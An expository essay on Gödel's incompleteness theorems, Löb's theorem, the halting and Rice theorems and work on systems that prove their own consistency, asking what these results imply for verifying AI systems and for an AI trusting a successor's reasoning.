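# Does Incompleteness Limit Artificial General Intelligence? What AI Systems Can and Cannot Establish About Themselves

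## What a formal system can and cannot prove about itself

Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. They concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could check every proof. If such a system is free of contradiction and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor refute. It also cannot prove that it is free of contradiction. Computers also follow exact rules, so people have long asked whether the theorems limit artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

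People who think incompleteness limits artificial general intelligence draw three different conclusions. The oldest is that machines cannot equal human reasoners. The philosopher J.R. Lucas argued in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose in books of 1989 and 1994, that every consistent machine misses some arithmetical truth that a human can see. Panu Raatikainen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, reports a wide consensus that arguments of this kind fail. The second, more recent conclusion is that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe, because no program can answer every question about the behaviour of programs. The third is that an AI system cannot vouch for itself or for a successor it builds, because no consistent formal system of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency.

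These conclusions start from different theorems, so one can be wrong while the others are right. The claim about human reasoners starts from Gödel's first theorem. The claim about verification starts from the halting theorem and Rice's theorem, which are about programs. The claim about self-trust starts from Gödel's second theorem and a later result by Martin Löb.

### Proofs as numbers

A formal system consists of a language, axioms and rules of proof that together let a program check whether a given text is a valid proof. There may be infinitely many axioms, as long as a program can recognise them, and they need not be true. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, one contradiction is enough to prove every statement, so a proof in an inconsistent system gives no reason to believe what it proves. A system is sound if everything it proves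 is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few axioms set the rules for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. Alone, they form a very weak system called Robinson arithmetic. Peano arithmetic adds induction, the principle that if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. Induction adds one axiom for each property the language can express, so the list of axioms is infinite.

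Consistency is a fact about texts, but arithmetic is about numbers, so Gödel gave every text a number in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems I*. The sign "0" has the number 1, "S" (meaning "the next number after") has 3, "not" has 5, and the few other basic signs are numbered similarly. The number of a string of signs is 2 to the power of the first sign's number, times 3 to the power of the second's, times 5 to the power of the third's, and so on through the primes. For example, the string "S0", which is the system's name for one, has the number 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and factorising 24 gives the string back. A proof is a sequence of strings, so it has a number as well.

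Under this code, "this text is a proof of that statement" becomes a relation between two numbers, as definite as "x is a multiple of y". The logician Richard Zach, in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme I’ (1931)*, counts 46 functions and relations that Gödel defined. Each of the first 45 can be worked out by a calculation of predictable length. The 45th is "x is a proof of y", so checking a proof always comes to an end. The 46th is "y is provable", which means that some number x is a proof of y. The search for such an x has no predictable length, because it ends if a proof exists and otherwise goes on for ever.

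We call the system T and write Prov(A) for the arithmetical formula that expresses "T proves A" through the code numbers. If T proves A, then T also proves Prov(A), since a calculation on the proof's code number confirms it. If T does not prove A, T may be unable to prove that fact.

### The first theorem

By the first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, any consistent formal system T that contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete. The proof constructs a sentence, G, that amounts to "G is not provable in T".

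The construction uses nothing more exotic than substitution. Putting the number 7 into the formula "x is even" gives "7 is even", and since this operation is mechanical, arithmetic can express it as an operation on codes. Nothing forbids putting into a formula that formula's own code number. So let B(x) be the formula "the sentence that results from putting x into the formula with code x is not provable in T". B(x) is a formula too, with a code of its own, say k. Put k into B(x) and call the resulting sentence G. What G claims to be unprovable is the sentence that results from putting k into the formula with code k, and that sentence is G. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the general version, in which any property that the language can express takes the place of unprovability. In each case T itself proves the equivalence, here

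G if and only if not Prov(G).

Gödel explained in a footnote that the sentence G only appears to be viciously circular. It first describes a definite formula by its place in an ordering, and that formula only afterwards turns out to be G itself. The equivalence between G and the statement that G is unprovable guarantees only that both are true or both are false, which is weaker than the usual gloss, "G says of itself that it is unprovable."

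Suppose T proves G. Then T proves Prov(G), because a proof exists and T can check it. But T also proves "if G, then not Prov(G)", so it proves not Prov(G) and is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G.

Suppose instead that T proves the negation of G. Then T proves Prov(G), which says that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, no such number exists, and T can prove separately that 0 does not code a proof of G, that 1 does not, and so on. T then proves that a number of a certain kind exists while refuting every candidate. This is not strictly a contradiction, so Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency to rule it out. It is enough to assume that T proves no false statement of the form "a number with this checkable property exists". Rosser removed the extra assumption by changing the sentence. His version amounts to "for every proof of this sentence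 there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code number". Because "smaller" limits the search, a finite calculation inside T settles either case, and consistency alone is enough.

If T is consistent, G has no proof in T, and G is true because it is the statement that no such proof exists. Someone who wants to assert G outright must therefore first know that T is consistent, and the standard reply to Lucas and Penrose starts from this requirement.

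Other systems can prove G. For example, T with G added as an axiom proves it in one line. This enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence, as does every further extension whose axioms a program can list. Incompleteness also affects theorems of ordinary mathematics. Goodstein's theorem, which Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944, states that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero. In 1982, Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it.

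### The second theorem

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert proposed putting all of mathematics into a formal system and then proving, by elementary reasoning about its proofs, that the system was consistent. Gödel set out to contribute to this programme. John von Neumann was in the audience when Gödel mentioned his first theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. In November von Neumann wrote to him with a corollary, which Gödel had already found and submitted for publication.

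Con(T) is the sentence "not Prov(0 = 1)". It expresses the consistency of T, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including 0 = 1. The second theorem is that a consistent T with enough arithmetic does not prove Con(T).

1. The first theorem includes the result "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G".
2. The reasoning behind that result uses only elementary facts about numbers and codes, so T can reproduce it. Hence T proves "if Con(T), then not Prov(G)".
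3. T proves that "not Prov(G)" is equivalent to G. Hence T proves "if Con(T), then G".
4. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G.
5. A consistent T does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T).

As Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, explains, the proof essentially consists in carrying out inside T an argument that people first gave about T. That is step 2, and it is where the labour lies. Gödel only sketched it and promised the details in a sequel that, as Zach records, he never wrote; David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first full proof in 1939. Löb later reduced what the step needs to three conditions on the formula Prov, for all sentences A and B:

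- if T proves A, then T proves Prov(A);
- T proves "if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A))";
- T proves "if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B)", where the arrow stands for "if … then".

Step 2 follows from these conditions. T proves "if Prov(G), then not G", which is half of the equivalence that defines G. By the first and third conditions, T proves "if Prov(Prov(G)), then Prov(not G)", and by the second it proves "if Prov(G), then Prov(Prov(G))". T therefore proves that if G has a proof, so does its negation, and then so does 0 = 1. The contrapositive is "if Con(T), then not Prov(G)".

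Gödel pointed out that the argument is constructive. Anyone who had a proof of Con(T) inside T could convert it into an explicit contradiction, so a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

T's inability to prove its own consistency, Con(T), is a smaller loss than it may seem. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency, so a proof of Con(T) in T would not reassure someone who doubted T, even if Gödel's theorem were false. A useful consistency proof has to rest on premises less doubtful than T itself. The theorem does not rule out proving T's consistency in another system, and some weaker systems can prove their own consistency.

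The second theorem also shows that a system can be consistent without being sound. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" produces another consistent system, because a contradiction in the new system would yield a proof, inside Peano arithmetic, that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which the theorem rules out. But the added axiom is false, so a reasoner working in the new system would be wrong about whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, even though it would never contradict itself.

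### Reflection and Löb's theorem

To rely on a system is to expect more of it than consistency. The natural way to express that reliance inside T is a reflection principle, the statement that whatever T proves is true. A single sentence cannot do the job, because the language of T has no formula that picks out the true sentences (a theorem of Alfred Tarski's). What T can express is a separate instance for each sentence A:

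if Prov(A), then A.

When A is "0 = 1", the instance is equivalent to Con(T), so T cannot prove all of them. Which ones can it prove?

In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence built like G but without the negation, which amounts to "this sentence is provable". Löb showed that it does in *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). The general result, known as Löb's theorem, is that if T proves "if P is provable, then P", then T proves P.

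For the proof, assume that T proves "if Prov(P), then P". By the substitution trick, there is a sentence L such that T proves "L if and only if (if Prov(L), then P)". Reasoning inside T, suppose that L is provable. Then "if Prov(L), then P" is provable. Prov(L) is also provable, by the second of Löb's conditions, so P is provable, by the third. P then follows from "if Prov(P), then P". T therefore proves "if Prov(L), then P", which is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the first condition, T also proves Prov(L), and from this and "if Prov(L), then P" it proves P.

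The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which P is the contradiction 0 = 1. If T proved Con(T), it would prove "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", and therefore 0 = 1.

The derivation also works in the other direction. Suppose that T proves "if Prov(P), then P", and let T′ be T with "not P" as an extra axiom. Then T′ proves "not Prov(P)". This statement is equivalent to the consistency of T′, because T′ is inconsistent exactly when T proves P. So T′ proves its own consistency. By the second theorem, T′ is inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

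By Löb's theorem, T proves the reflection instance for A ("if T proves A, then A is true") only if it already proves A, in which case the instance adds nothing. Peano arithmetic does not prove Goodstein's theorem, so it does not prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem is true" either. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of T therefore cannot derive within T the general policy of acting on whatever T proves. The same obstacle arises if the agent tries to approve in advance the conclusions of a successor that reasons in T. This problem is more specific than the one about consistency, and it is the real basis of the claim that an AI system cannot vouch for itself.

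### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

The claim that nobody can verify advanced AI draws on the theory of computation, a neighbouring part of logic that studies programs. "Undecidable" has two senses in this literature. In Gödel's title, it describes a single proposition that a system neither proves nor refutes, for which "independent" is a clearer word. In the theory of computation, it describes a class of questions that no single program can answer correctly in every case. The rest of the discussion uses the second sense.

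The halting theorem goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of computing machines. According to the theorem, no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input or run forever.

Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p as input and runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever. If H outputs "no", D halts at once. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong in either case, so no such H exists. The proof gives an object its own description, the same trick that produced G.

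A form of the first incompleteness theorem follows from the fact that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose a formal system T proved no false statement about halting and settled every case. A program could then decide halting by going through all possible texts in order of length, checking whether each is a valid proof in T, and stopping at the first proof that settles the case in question. Since no program can decide halting, any T that proves no false statement about halting must leave some case open. If T includes basic arithmetic, every open case involves a program that runs forever, because whenever a program halts, T can prove it by recording the finite run.

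In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to almost every question about a program's results. His theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. "Never outputs a password" is one example. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. The theorem does not cover properties that depend on a program's text or speed. A program can check whether another has fewer than a thousand lines by counting them, and anyone can test whether a program stops within a hundred steps by running it for a hundred steps.

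The proof shows that a program able to decide a semantic property could also decide halting. Suppose that a program R decides some semantic property, and that a program which never halts on any input lacks it (if such a program has the property, the same argument works for the property's negation). Let q be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program p halts on input x, we can build a new program that runs p on x, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like q. If p halts on x, the new program has the property. If p runs forever, the new program never reaches q, so it never halts on any input and lacks the property. R's answer for the new program would therefore settle whether p halts on x, which no program can do in every case.

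If "safe" is a property of a program's outputs, Rice's theorem applies to it, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe. This does not by itself rule out verifying a particular AI system, since a person or a tool may well prove things about one program without having a method that works for all of them.

### What the theorems assume

Peter Smith separates the short, deep proof that any theory with certain features is incomplete from the mostly tedious work of checking that a given theory has those features. Popular accounts conflate the two. Logicians have done the checking for Peano arithmetic, but most of the argument about AI systems is over whether they have the required features.

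| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| First incompleteness theorem | T is consistent; a program can list the axioms; T contains at least Robinson arithmetic |
| Second incompleteness theorem | The same, with somewhat more arithmetic for the standard proof; Prov meets Löb's three conditions |
| Löb's theorem | As for the second theorem, but without the assumption of consistency (an inconsistent T proves P anyway) |
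| Halting theorem and Rice's theorem | The questions range over all programs in a general-purpose language, with no limit on memory or running time; one program must answer every question correctly |

The incompleteness theorems need each of their assumptions. Without consistency, for example, they fail, because an inconsistent system proves every statement and is therefore complete. Both people and language models trained on what people write contradict themselves, so it is doubtful that either is a consistent system.

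The requirement that a program can list the axioms excludes the set of all true statements of arithmetic, which would otherwise be a consistent and complete set of axioms. An AI model whose parameters, input schedule and random choices are fixed meets the requirement in one sense, since a program can list everything the model would ever output. It is less clear what the fixed list would be for a system that keeps learning from people and instruments outside it.

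"Enough arithmetic" means, roughly, both addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of addition alone is complete and that a program can decide every question in it. Tarski later proved the same for the arithmetic of the real numbers and for elementary geometry. The incompleteness theorems do not apply to these theories, which are useful despite their limited scope.

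The condition on the proof predicate is the subtlest. Rosser's alternative predicate counts something as a proof of a sentence only if no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. If T is consistent, this predicate picks out exactly the same theorems as the ordinary one. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T can prove its own "consistency" when Rosser's predicate is used to express it. The second theorem thus depends on how a system represents its proofs as well as on which proofs it has. Applying the theorem to an AI system requires specifying which of the system's outputs count as theorems and which formula inside the system stands for "I can prove this".

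## How much of its own consistency a system can prove

The second incompleteness theorem still allows partial results. Some weak systems can prove their own consistency outright. Stronger systems can prove that no proof up to a given length reaches a contradiction, or prove of each individual proof that it does not reach one. The value of these results depends on what a system's proof of its own consistency could show.

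The existence of a self-proof is no evidence that a system is consistent, since an inconsistent system has one too. In *Provability of Consistency*, the logician Sergei Artemov (2026) answers that a worthwhile self-proof has two parts. The first is an ordinary mathematical argument that the system is consistent, which people can judge on its merits. The second is a translation of that argument into the system, which shows that the argument assumes nothing beyond the system's own axioms. On this view, a self-proof shows that anyone who already accepts the axioms can believe they are consistent without a further assumption.

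### Systems with an axiom of their own consistency

Dan Willard, of the State University of New York at Albany, published from 1993 onwards on systems that do prove their own consistency. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, calls a set of axioms together with a method of proof "self-justifying" if it meets two conditions:

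- one of its theorems states that the method, applied to these axioms, never produces a contradiction;
- the axioms are in fact consistent.

An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent. It is also easy to make a system prove its own consistency by adding an axiom that amounts to "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence". The substitution trick behind Gödel's sentence G makes "this sentence" precise. Stephen Kleene described how to encode such an axiom, and he and others warned that it can make a consistent system inconsistent. This happens with Peano arithmetic, because the enlarged system proves its own consistency and contains enough arithmetic for the second theorem to apply. The inconsistency caused by adding the axiom makes the axiom false.

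Willard avoided this outcome by assuming less about arithmetic. In ordinary arithmetic, multiplication is total, which means any two numbers have a product. Willard's systems can express "x times y is z" and prove that the order of x and y makes no difference, but most of them do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product. They define multiplication through division, which never gives a result larger than the numbers it starts from. For x and y above zero, z is the product if z ÷ x, rounded down, equals y and (z − 1) ÷ x, rounded down, is less than y. Such a system can prove that 3 × 4 = 12, because 12 ÷ 3 is 4 and 11 ÷ 3 rounds down to 3, which is less than 4.

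The missing assumption matters because multiplication makes numbers grow fast. Starting from 2 and squaring n times gives a number with about 2ⁿ binary digits, so a short proof can establish that numbers far too long to write down exist. Doubling n times adds only n digits. Roughly, Gödel's argument can work inside a system only if the system can prove that very large code numbers exist, so the argument fails when numbers grow too slowly.

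Willard's other concession concerns the method of proof. In an ordinary proof, a reasoner can prove a lemma and then use it, inferring B from A and "if A then B". A semantic tableau starts from the negation of the statement to be proved and breaks it down until every branch contains a contradiction. Tableaux lack the inference rule for using lemmas, so they can be much longer, although both methods prove the same theorems. A weak system may be unable to prove this equivalence. For such a system, "no tableau leads to a contradiction" is a weaker claim than "no ordinary proof leads to a contradiction", and easier to prove.

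Willard found systems with total addition that prove their own consistency for tableaux. He also found systems that prove it for ordinary proofs, but these do not even prove that every number has a next number. Few stronger systems can do the same. Results by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay, Edward Nelson, and Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris together imply that a natural system cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it proves that every number has a next one. (Solovay told Willard of his part privately in 1994 and never published a precise proof.) Willard also strengthened work by Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski, showing that most systems with total multiplication cannot prove their own consistency even for tableaux.

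*On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (Willard, 2013) allows tableaux to use lemmas that say only that every number, or some number, has a checkable property. A system with total addition can still prove that such tableaux never yield both a sentence of the form "every number has this checkable property" and its negation. If the lemmas may also take the form "for every number there is another such that …", the incompleteness theorem applies again. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) shows that the theorem also applies to Willard's exceptions if every instance of "A or not A" counts as an axiom of logic instead of a theorem to be derived. This change normally adds no theorems, but it shortens tableaux, which in these systems is enough to produce a contradiction.

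Despite their weakness, these systems can prove a version of every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has the form "every number has this checkable property". Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. Willard achieves this by adding, for each sentence of that form, the axiom "if Peano arithmetic proves this sentence, then it is true". For the sentence 0 = 1, the axiom amounts to the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The system's proofs of Peano arithmetic's consistency and of its own therefore both rest on axioms that Willard added. He proves from outside the system that it is consistent, assuming that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true. He compares the self-consistency axiom to an instinctive faith and grants that it is less than a full proof.

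Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, argues that this loss matters little, because no engineering problem requires a short proof that some number has more binary digits than the universe has atoms. This seems right for calculation, since the system can still multiply any two numbers it is given. The loss matters more for general theorems, because the system cannot justify the first step of an argument that begins "let z be the product of x and y" for arbitrary x and y.

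Another compromise keeps the system strong but restricts which proofs the consistency claim covers. Cheng (2020), in *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, notes that a broad class of theories with finitely many axioms can prove that no lemma-free proof of a contradiction has a code number within a certain initial range. The range contains every ordinary number, but the theory cannot prove that it does. Pudlák showed that no consistent system that includes Robinson arithmetic can prove the corresponding claim about ordinary proofs for any such range.

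### Consistency up to a given length

The most useful restriction of this kind limits the length of the proofs considered. The bounded consistency statement Con(T, n) is the statement that no proof of a contradiction in T has n symbols or fewer. Every consistent T with basic arithmetic can prove Con(T, n) for each particular n, because there are finitely many texts of at most that length and a calculation can check them all. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols and n = 100, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ such texts, so nobody could ever write down a proof that checks each one.

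Much shorter proofs exist. Pudlák (2016) reports in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that when T is Peano arithmetic or the standard axioms of set theory, the shortest proof of Con(T, n) in T has a length at most polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. For many theories with finitely many axioms, the bound is proportional to n. These proofs are shorter because they reason about truth. A proof of n symbols contains no formula longer than n, and T can define truth for formulas up to a fixed length, even though it cannot define truth for all formulas. T then proves that the axioms within that length are true, that the rules of proof preserve truth and that 0 = 1 is not true.

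Harvey Friedman proved a lower bound on the length of n^ε, for some fixed ε > 0. This bound may grow slowly, since ε may be small, but it rules out certificates of roughly constant length.

Pudlák (2020), in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, shows that a program can write out these short proofs in polynomial time and that even a very weak arithmetic can prove that the program always succeeds. Peano arithmetic (PA) therefore proves "for every n, PA proves Con(PA, n)". Yet it does not prove "for every n, Con(PA, n)", which is its full consistency. Passing from the first statement to the second requires a reflection principle that, by Löb's theorem, PA cannot prove.

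A reasoner with a finite lifetime has no use for a proof of full consistency if it will never handle a proof longer than N symbols, because Con(T, N) covers every proof it will ever write. The length of the proof of Con(T, N) still matters, since the reasoner has to be able to write that proof too. If the shortest proof of Con(T, n) had n² symbols, a reasoner limited to a million symbols could certify only proofs of up to a thousand symbols. If the length were proportional to n, the longest proofs it could certify would be shorter than its limit by only a constant factor.

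The certificate is also only as trustworthy as T, because if T contains a short contradiction, it also has a short proof that it contains none. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, therefore asks what would convince someone who trusts only a much weaker system. A proof in that system that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of any feasible length would persuade her that looking for one is a waste of time. Pudlák and others conjecture that the length of such proofs grows faster than any polynomial in n. If they are right, any proof she could read would rule out only contradictions far shorter than the proof, which would give her little reason to stop searching.

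A system also seems to need longer proofs to certify a stronger system than to certify itself. Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for T with Con(T) added as an axiom, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) report in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*. But they found that Peano arithmetic does have polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for Peano arithmetic plus a weakened, "slow" statement of its own consistency.

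### A separate proof for each derivation

Artemov goes further and claims that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency without any bound on length. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) argues that logicians have been testing the wrong statement, Con(PA), which is the single sentence "for all x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov reads Hilbert's idea of consistency as an infinite series of sentences: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it proves each of these by calculation, so adding them all as axioms gains nothing, whereas adding Con(PA) gives a stronger system. Artemov's *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) concludes that the unprovability of Con(PA) does not make consistency unprovable.

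The gap arises because the axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in structures that add elements larger than every ordinary number. In these structures, "for all x" covers the added elements too. Con(PA) is false in some of them because an added element behaves like the code of a proof of a contradiction, although it corresponds to no finite text.

Proving every sentence in the series is still not enough, because infinitely many proofs do not make up one proof. Artemov asks for a "selector proof", which is a procedure that turns each n into a proof of the nth sentence, plus one finite proof that the procedure always works.

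1. Take any proof D in Peano arithmetic and compute a bound on the complexity of its formulas.
2. Write down a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity.
3. Show that every axiom used in D is true by this definition and that every rule of proof preserves truth, so every line of D is true.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, it is not a line of D.

All the steps are mechanical, and Peano arithmetic proves that they produce a correct proof for every D. Because the definition of truth changes with D, the argument avoids Tarski's theorem that no single definition covers all sentences. According to Artemov, the second incompleteness theorem still rules out selector proofs whose individual proofs all use axioms from one finite list of Peano arithmetic's axioms. His selector proof requires more and more induction axioms as D becomes more complex.

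He also points out that mathematicians accept such proofs elsewhere. The principle of complete induction, for example, covers infinitely many formulas, and the textbook proof is a recipe that works for any of them.

Logicians argued over an earlier version of the claim on a mailing list in 2019. Timothy Chow took Artemov to hold that a series is provable by elementary means whenever each member is. In that case, a proof of Goldbach's conjecture by any method would make it provable by elementary means, because anyone can check each even number by calculation. Artemov (2019), in a post also called *Provability of Consistency*, denied holding this, and his later definition also requires Peano arithmetic itself to prove that the procedure works. This requirement excludes some cases, since Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed that Peano arithmetic has no selector proof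 of the consistency of Peano arithmetic plus Con(PA), although it can check each instance.

The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck raised a harder problem. If a theory counts as consistent in the new sense whenever it proves, for each n, that n does not code a contradiction, then a weak system can prove that Peano arithmetic plus the axiom 0 = 1 is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including the required statements, and if the theory is consistent, calculation confirms them. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Artemov (2019) replied that he had examined and rejected this notion.

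Adding an explicit procedure does not remove the difficulty, however, as Artemov acknowledges in his 2024 paper. One such procedure checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it does, the procedure derives "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" from the contradiction. If it doesn't, the procedure confirms the statement by calculation. Peano arithmetic proves that this procedure always works, so it meets the formal definition of a selector proof. Artemov calls it fake because it would approve even a proof that did contain a contradiction. He distinguishes it from his own procedure by an informal judgement about which argument establishes consistency. He answers that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem needs a similar judgement, to set aside Rosser's artificial way of expressing consistency. The answer is fair, but a checker that tests only the formal conditions would accept both procedures,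 which is a problem for anyone who hopes for automatic self-justification.

Critics also question the final step. Peano arithmetic proves that for every x there is a proof that x does not code a contradiction. Concluding that no x codes a contradiction requires assuming that what Peano arithmetic proves is true. Artemov can take this step inside Peano arithmetic for any particular number, but not for all numbers at once. Some critics add that the variables of Peano arithmetic normally stand for ordinary numbers, so Con(PA) means exactly that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the infinite elements are irrelevant. Heck (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that if proofs of whole series count, Hilbert needs a proof that the system with such proofs is consistent. Artemov replies that such proofs add no new theorems to Peano arithmetic.

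Opinion on Artemov's argument remains divided. Cheng credits Artemov with vindicating Hilbert's programme to some extent. Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, thought that results of this kind had been known for a long time. The mathematics is hardly in dispute, and the disagreement is mostly over what should count as "consistency". In practice, Peano arithmetic can confirm that each proof is free of contradiction once it has been written. An agent that wants to commit itself to whatever it or its successor will prove needs that assurance for all future proofs in advance, which Artemov's argument does not supply.

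### Consistency proofs that add an assumption

Any proof of Con(PA) must use an assumption that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Gerhard Gentzen gave such a proof in 1936. He assigned each proof in Peano arithmetic an ordinal, a kind of number that continues the counting sequence past infinity, and showed that any proof of a contradiction could be turned into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this step would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. Gentzen's extra assumption is that no such sequence exists below an ordinal called ε₀. The rest of his argument can be carried out in a system much weaker than Peano arithmetic. His proof replaces trust in all of Peano arithmetic's induction axioms with trust in one longer but simpler form of induction. Logicians still disagree about whether that settles Hilbert's question.

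In 1939, Alan Turing proposed adding a system's consistency as an axiom when the system cannot prove it, then repeating the step with the new system. Starting from Peano arithmetic, this produces an infinite sequence of systems, each able to prove that the previous one is consistent. Combining them all gives a first infinite stage, from which the process can continue. Turing showed that every true sentence of the form "every number has this checkable property" becomes provable just after that stage. In 1962, Solomon Feferman extended the result to all true sentences of arithmetic by using a reflection principle stronger than the consistency statement at each step. The process is not a method for discovering truths, because an infinite stage can be described inside arithmetic in many ways, and choosing a description that yields a given truth can require already knowing that truth.

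Any proof at the first infinite stage uses finitely many axioms, so it already belongs to one of the finite stages, and the consistency of that finite stage is among the combined system's axioms. The combined system can therefore prove, for any one of its own proofs, that the axioms used are consistent. It still cannot prove that all its axioms together are consistent.

### Proof assistants that verify themselves

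Proof assistants are programs that check mathematical proofs line by line, usually with a small core, called the kernel, that makes the final check. Trusting a proof assistant means trusting that its logic is consistent and that its code follows that logic. Gödel's theorem restricts only what the assistant can prove about its logic. Errors in the code are a more ordinary concern.

In 2006, John Harrison used the HOL Light theorem prover to prove two consistency theorems about a detailed model of its own kernel, which has only about 400 lines of code. The model left out the rules for introducing definitions. HOL Light can prove that its logic is consistent without the axiom that an infinite collection exists. To prove consistency with that axiom included, Harrison had to add a new axiom that provides a much larger universe of sets. In both cases, the system used for the proof is stronger than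 the system it proves consistent, as Gödel's theorem requires.

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built and described in 2009, starts with a simple proof checker and replaces it with a series of faster ones that accept bigger steps. Before each replacement, the current checker verifies a proof that the new one accepts only statements that the original could also have proved. These proofs don't establish that the original logic is consistent, so the second incompleteness theorem doesn't rule them out. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used a separate proof assistant, HOL4, to prove Milawa sound down to the machine code that runs it. Their proof relies on HOL4's stronger logic and on a mathematical model of the processor.

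In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a reimplementation of HOL Light verified in the same way. They proved in HOL4 that whatever Candle accepts as a theorem is true, and the proof again extends down to machine code. Because HOL4 and HOL Light have essentially the same logic, the proof must assume something HOL4 cannot prove, namely that there is a universe of sets large enough to interpret that logic.

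Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean (2024) is a checker for the proof assistant Lean, written in Lean. It was fast enough to recheck Lean's main mathematical library. Carneiro set out to prove that the checker follows a formal description of Lean's logic, but in 2024 the proof was unfinished and relied on unproved conjectures about that logic. Even a finished proof would not show that the logic is consistent. Carneiro had argued for its consistency in 2019, for an earlier version of Lean, by assuming set theory with additional axioms stating that very large infinite sets exist.

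## The difference between incomplete, undecidable and impossible

Engineers use proof assistants mostly to verify other programs. Rice's theorem may seem to forbid this, since no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a semantic property such as "never outputs a password". Whether the theorem really stands in the way depends on which of five claims is at issue. People often run them together:

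- some true statement has no proof in a given formal system (unprovability);
- no single program answers every question in a certain class correctly (undecidability);
- some program answers every question in the class, but in the worst case it takes too long to be useful (intractability);
- no method can establish that one particular system has a certain property;
- nobody can find out anything useful about that system.

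Gödel's theorems show that some statements are unprovable in certain formal systems, and the halting theorem and Rice's theorem show that some problems are undecidable. These theorems do not imply that a particular AI system is unverifiable or unknowable.

A decidable problem can still be intractable, meaning that solving it would take too long to be practical. The halting theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input has finitely many possible states, so it either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. A tool that tracks the states can eventually determine which, but one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this may take far too long. A problem with a bad worst case may still be manageable in practice. For example, no known method is fast on every case of Boolean satisfiability,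 the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false, but industrial programs solve many large cases.

### One program or all programs

The halting theorem shows that every checker fails on some program. This does not imply that there is one program on which every checker fails, just as "every lock has a key" does not imply "one key opens every lock". The proof uses the checker H to build the program D on which H fails. A different checker has a different D, and may well give the correct answer for the original one. A University of Illinois course text applies the same caveat to all undecidability results, which rule out only a method that solves every instance.

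Undecidability arises only for infinite classes of questions. For any single program, some checker correctly reports whether it halts, because either a checker that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" must be right. The same is true of any finite list of programs, since some table of yeses and noes contains the right answer for each of them.

This reply is inadequate, though, because a checker that always prints "yes" gives nobody a reason to believe the answer. To rely on an answer, we must also know which of the two checkers is right, so part of the sceptic's claim still holds.

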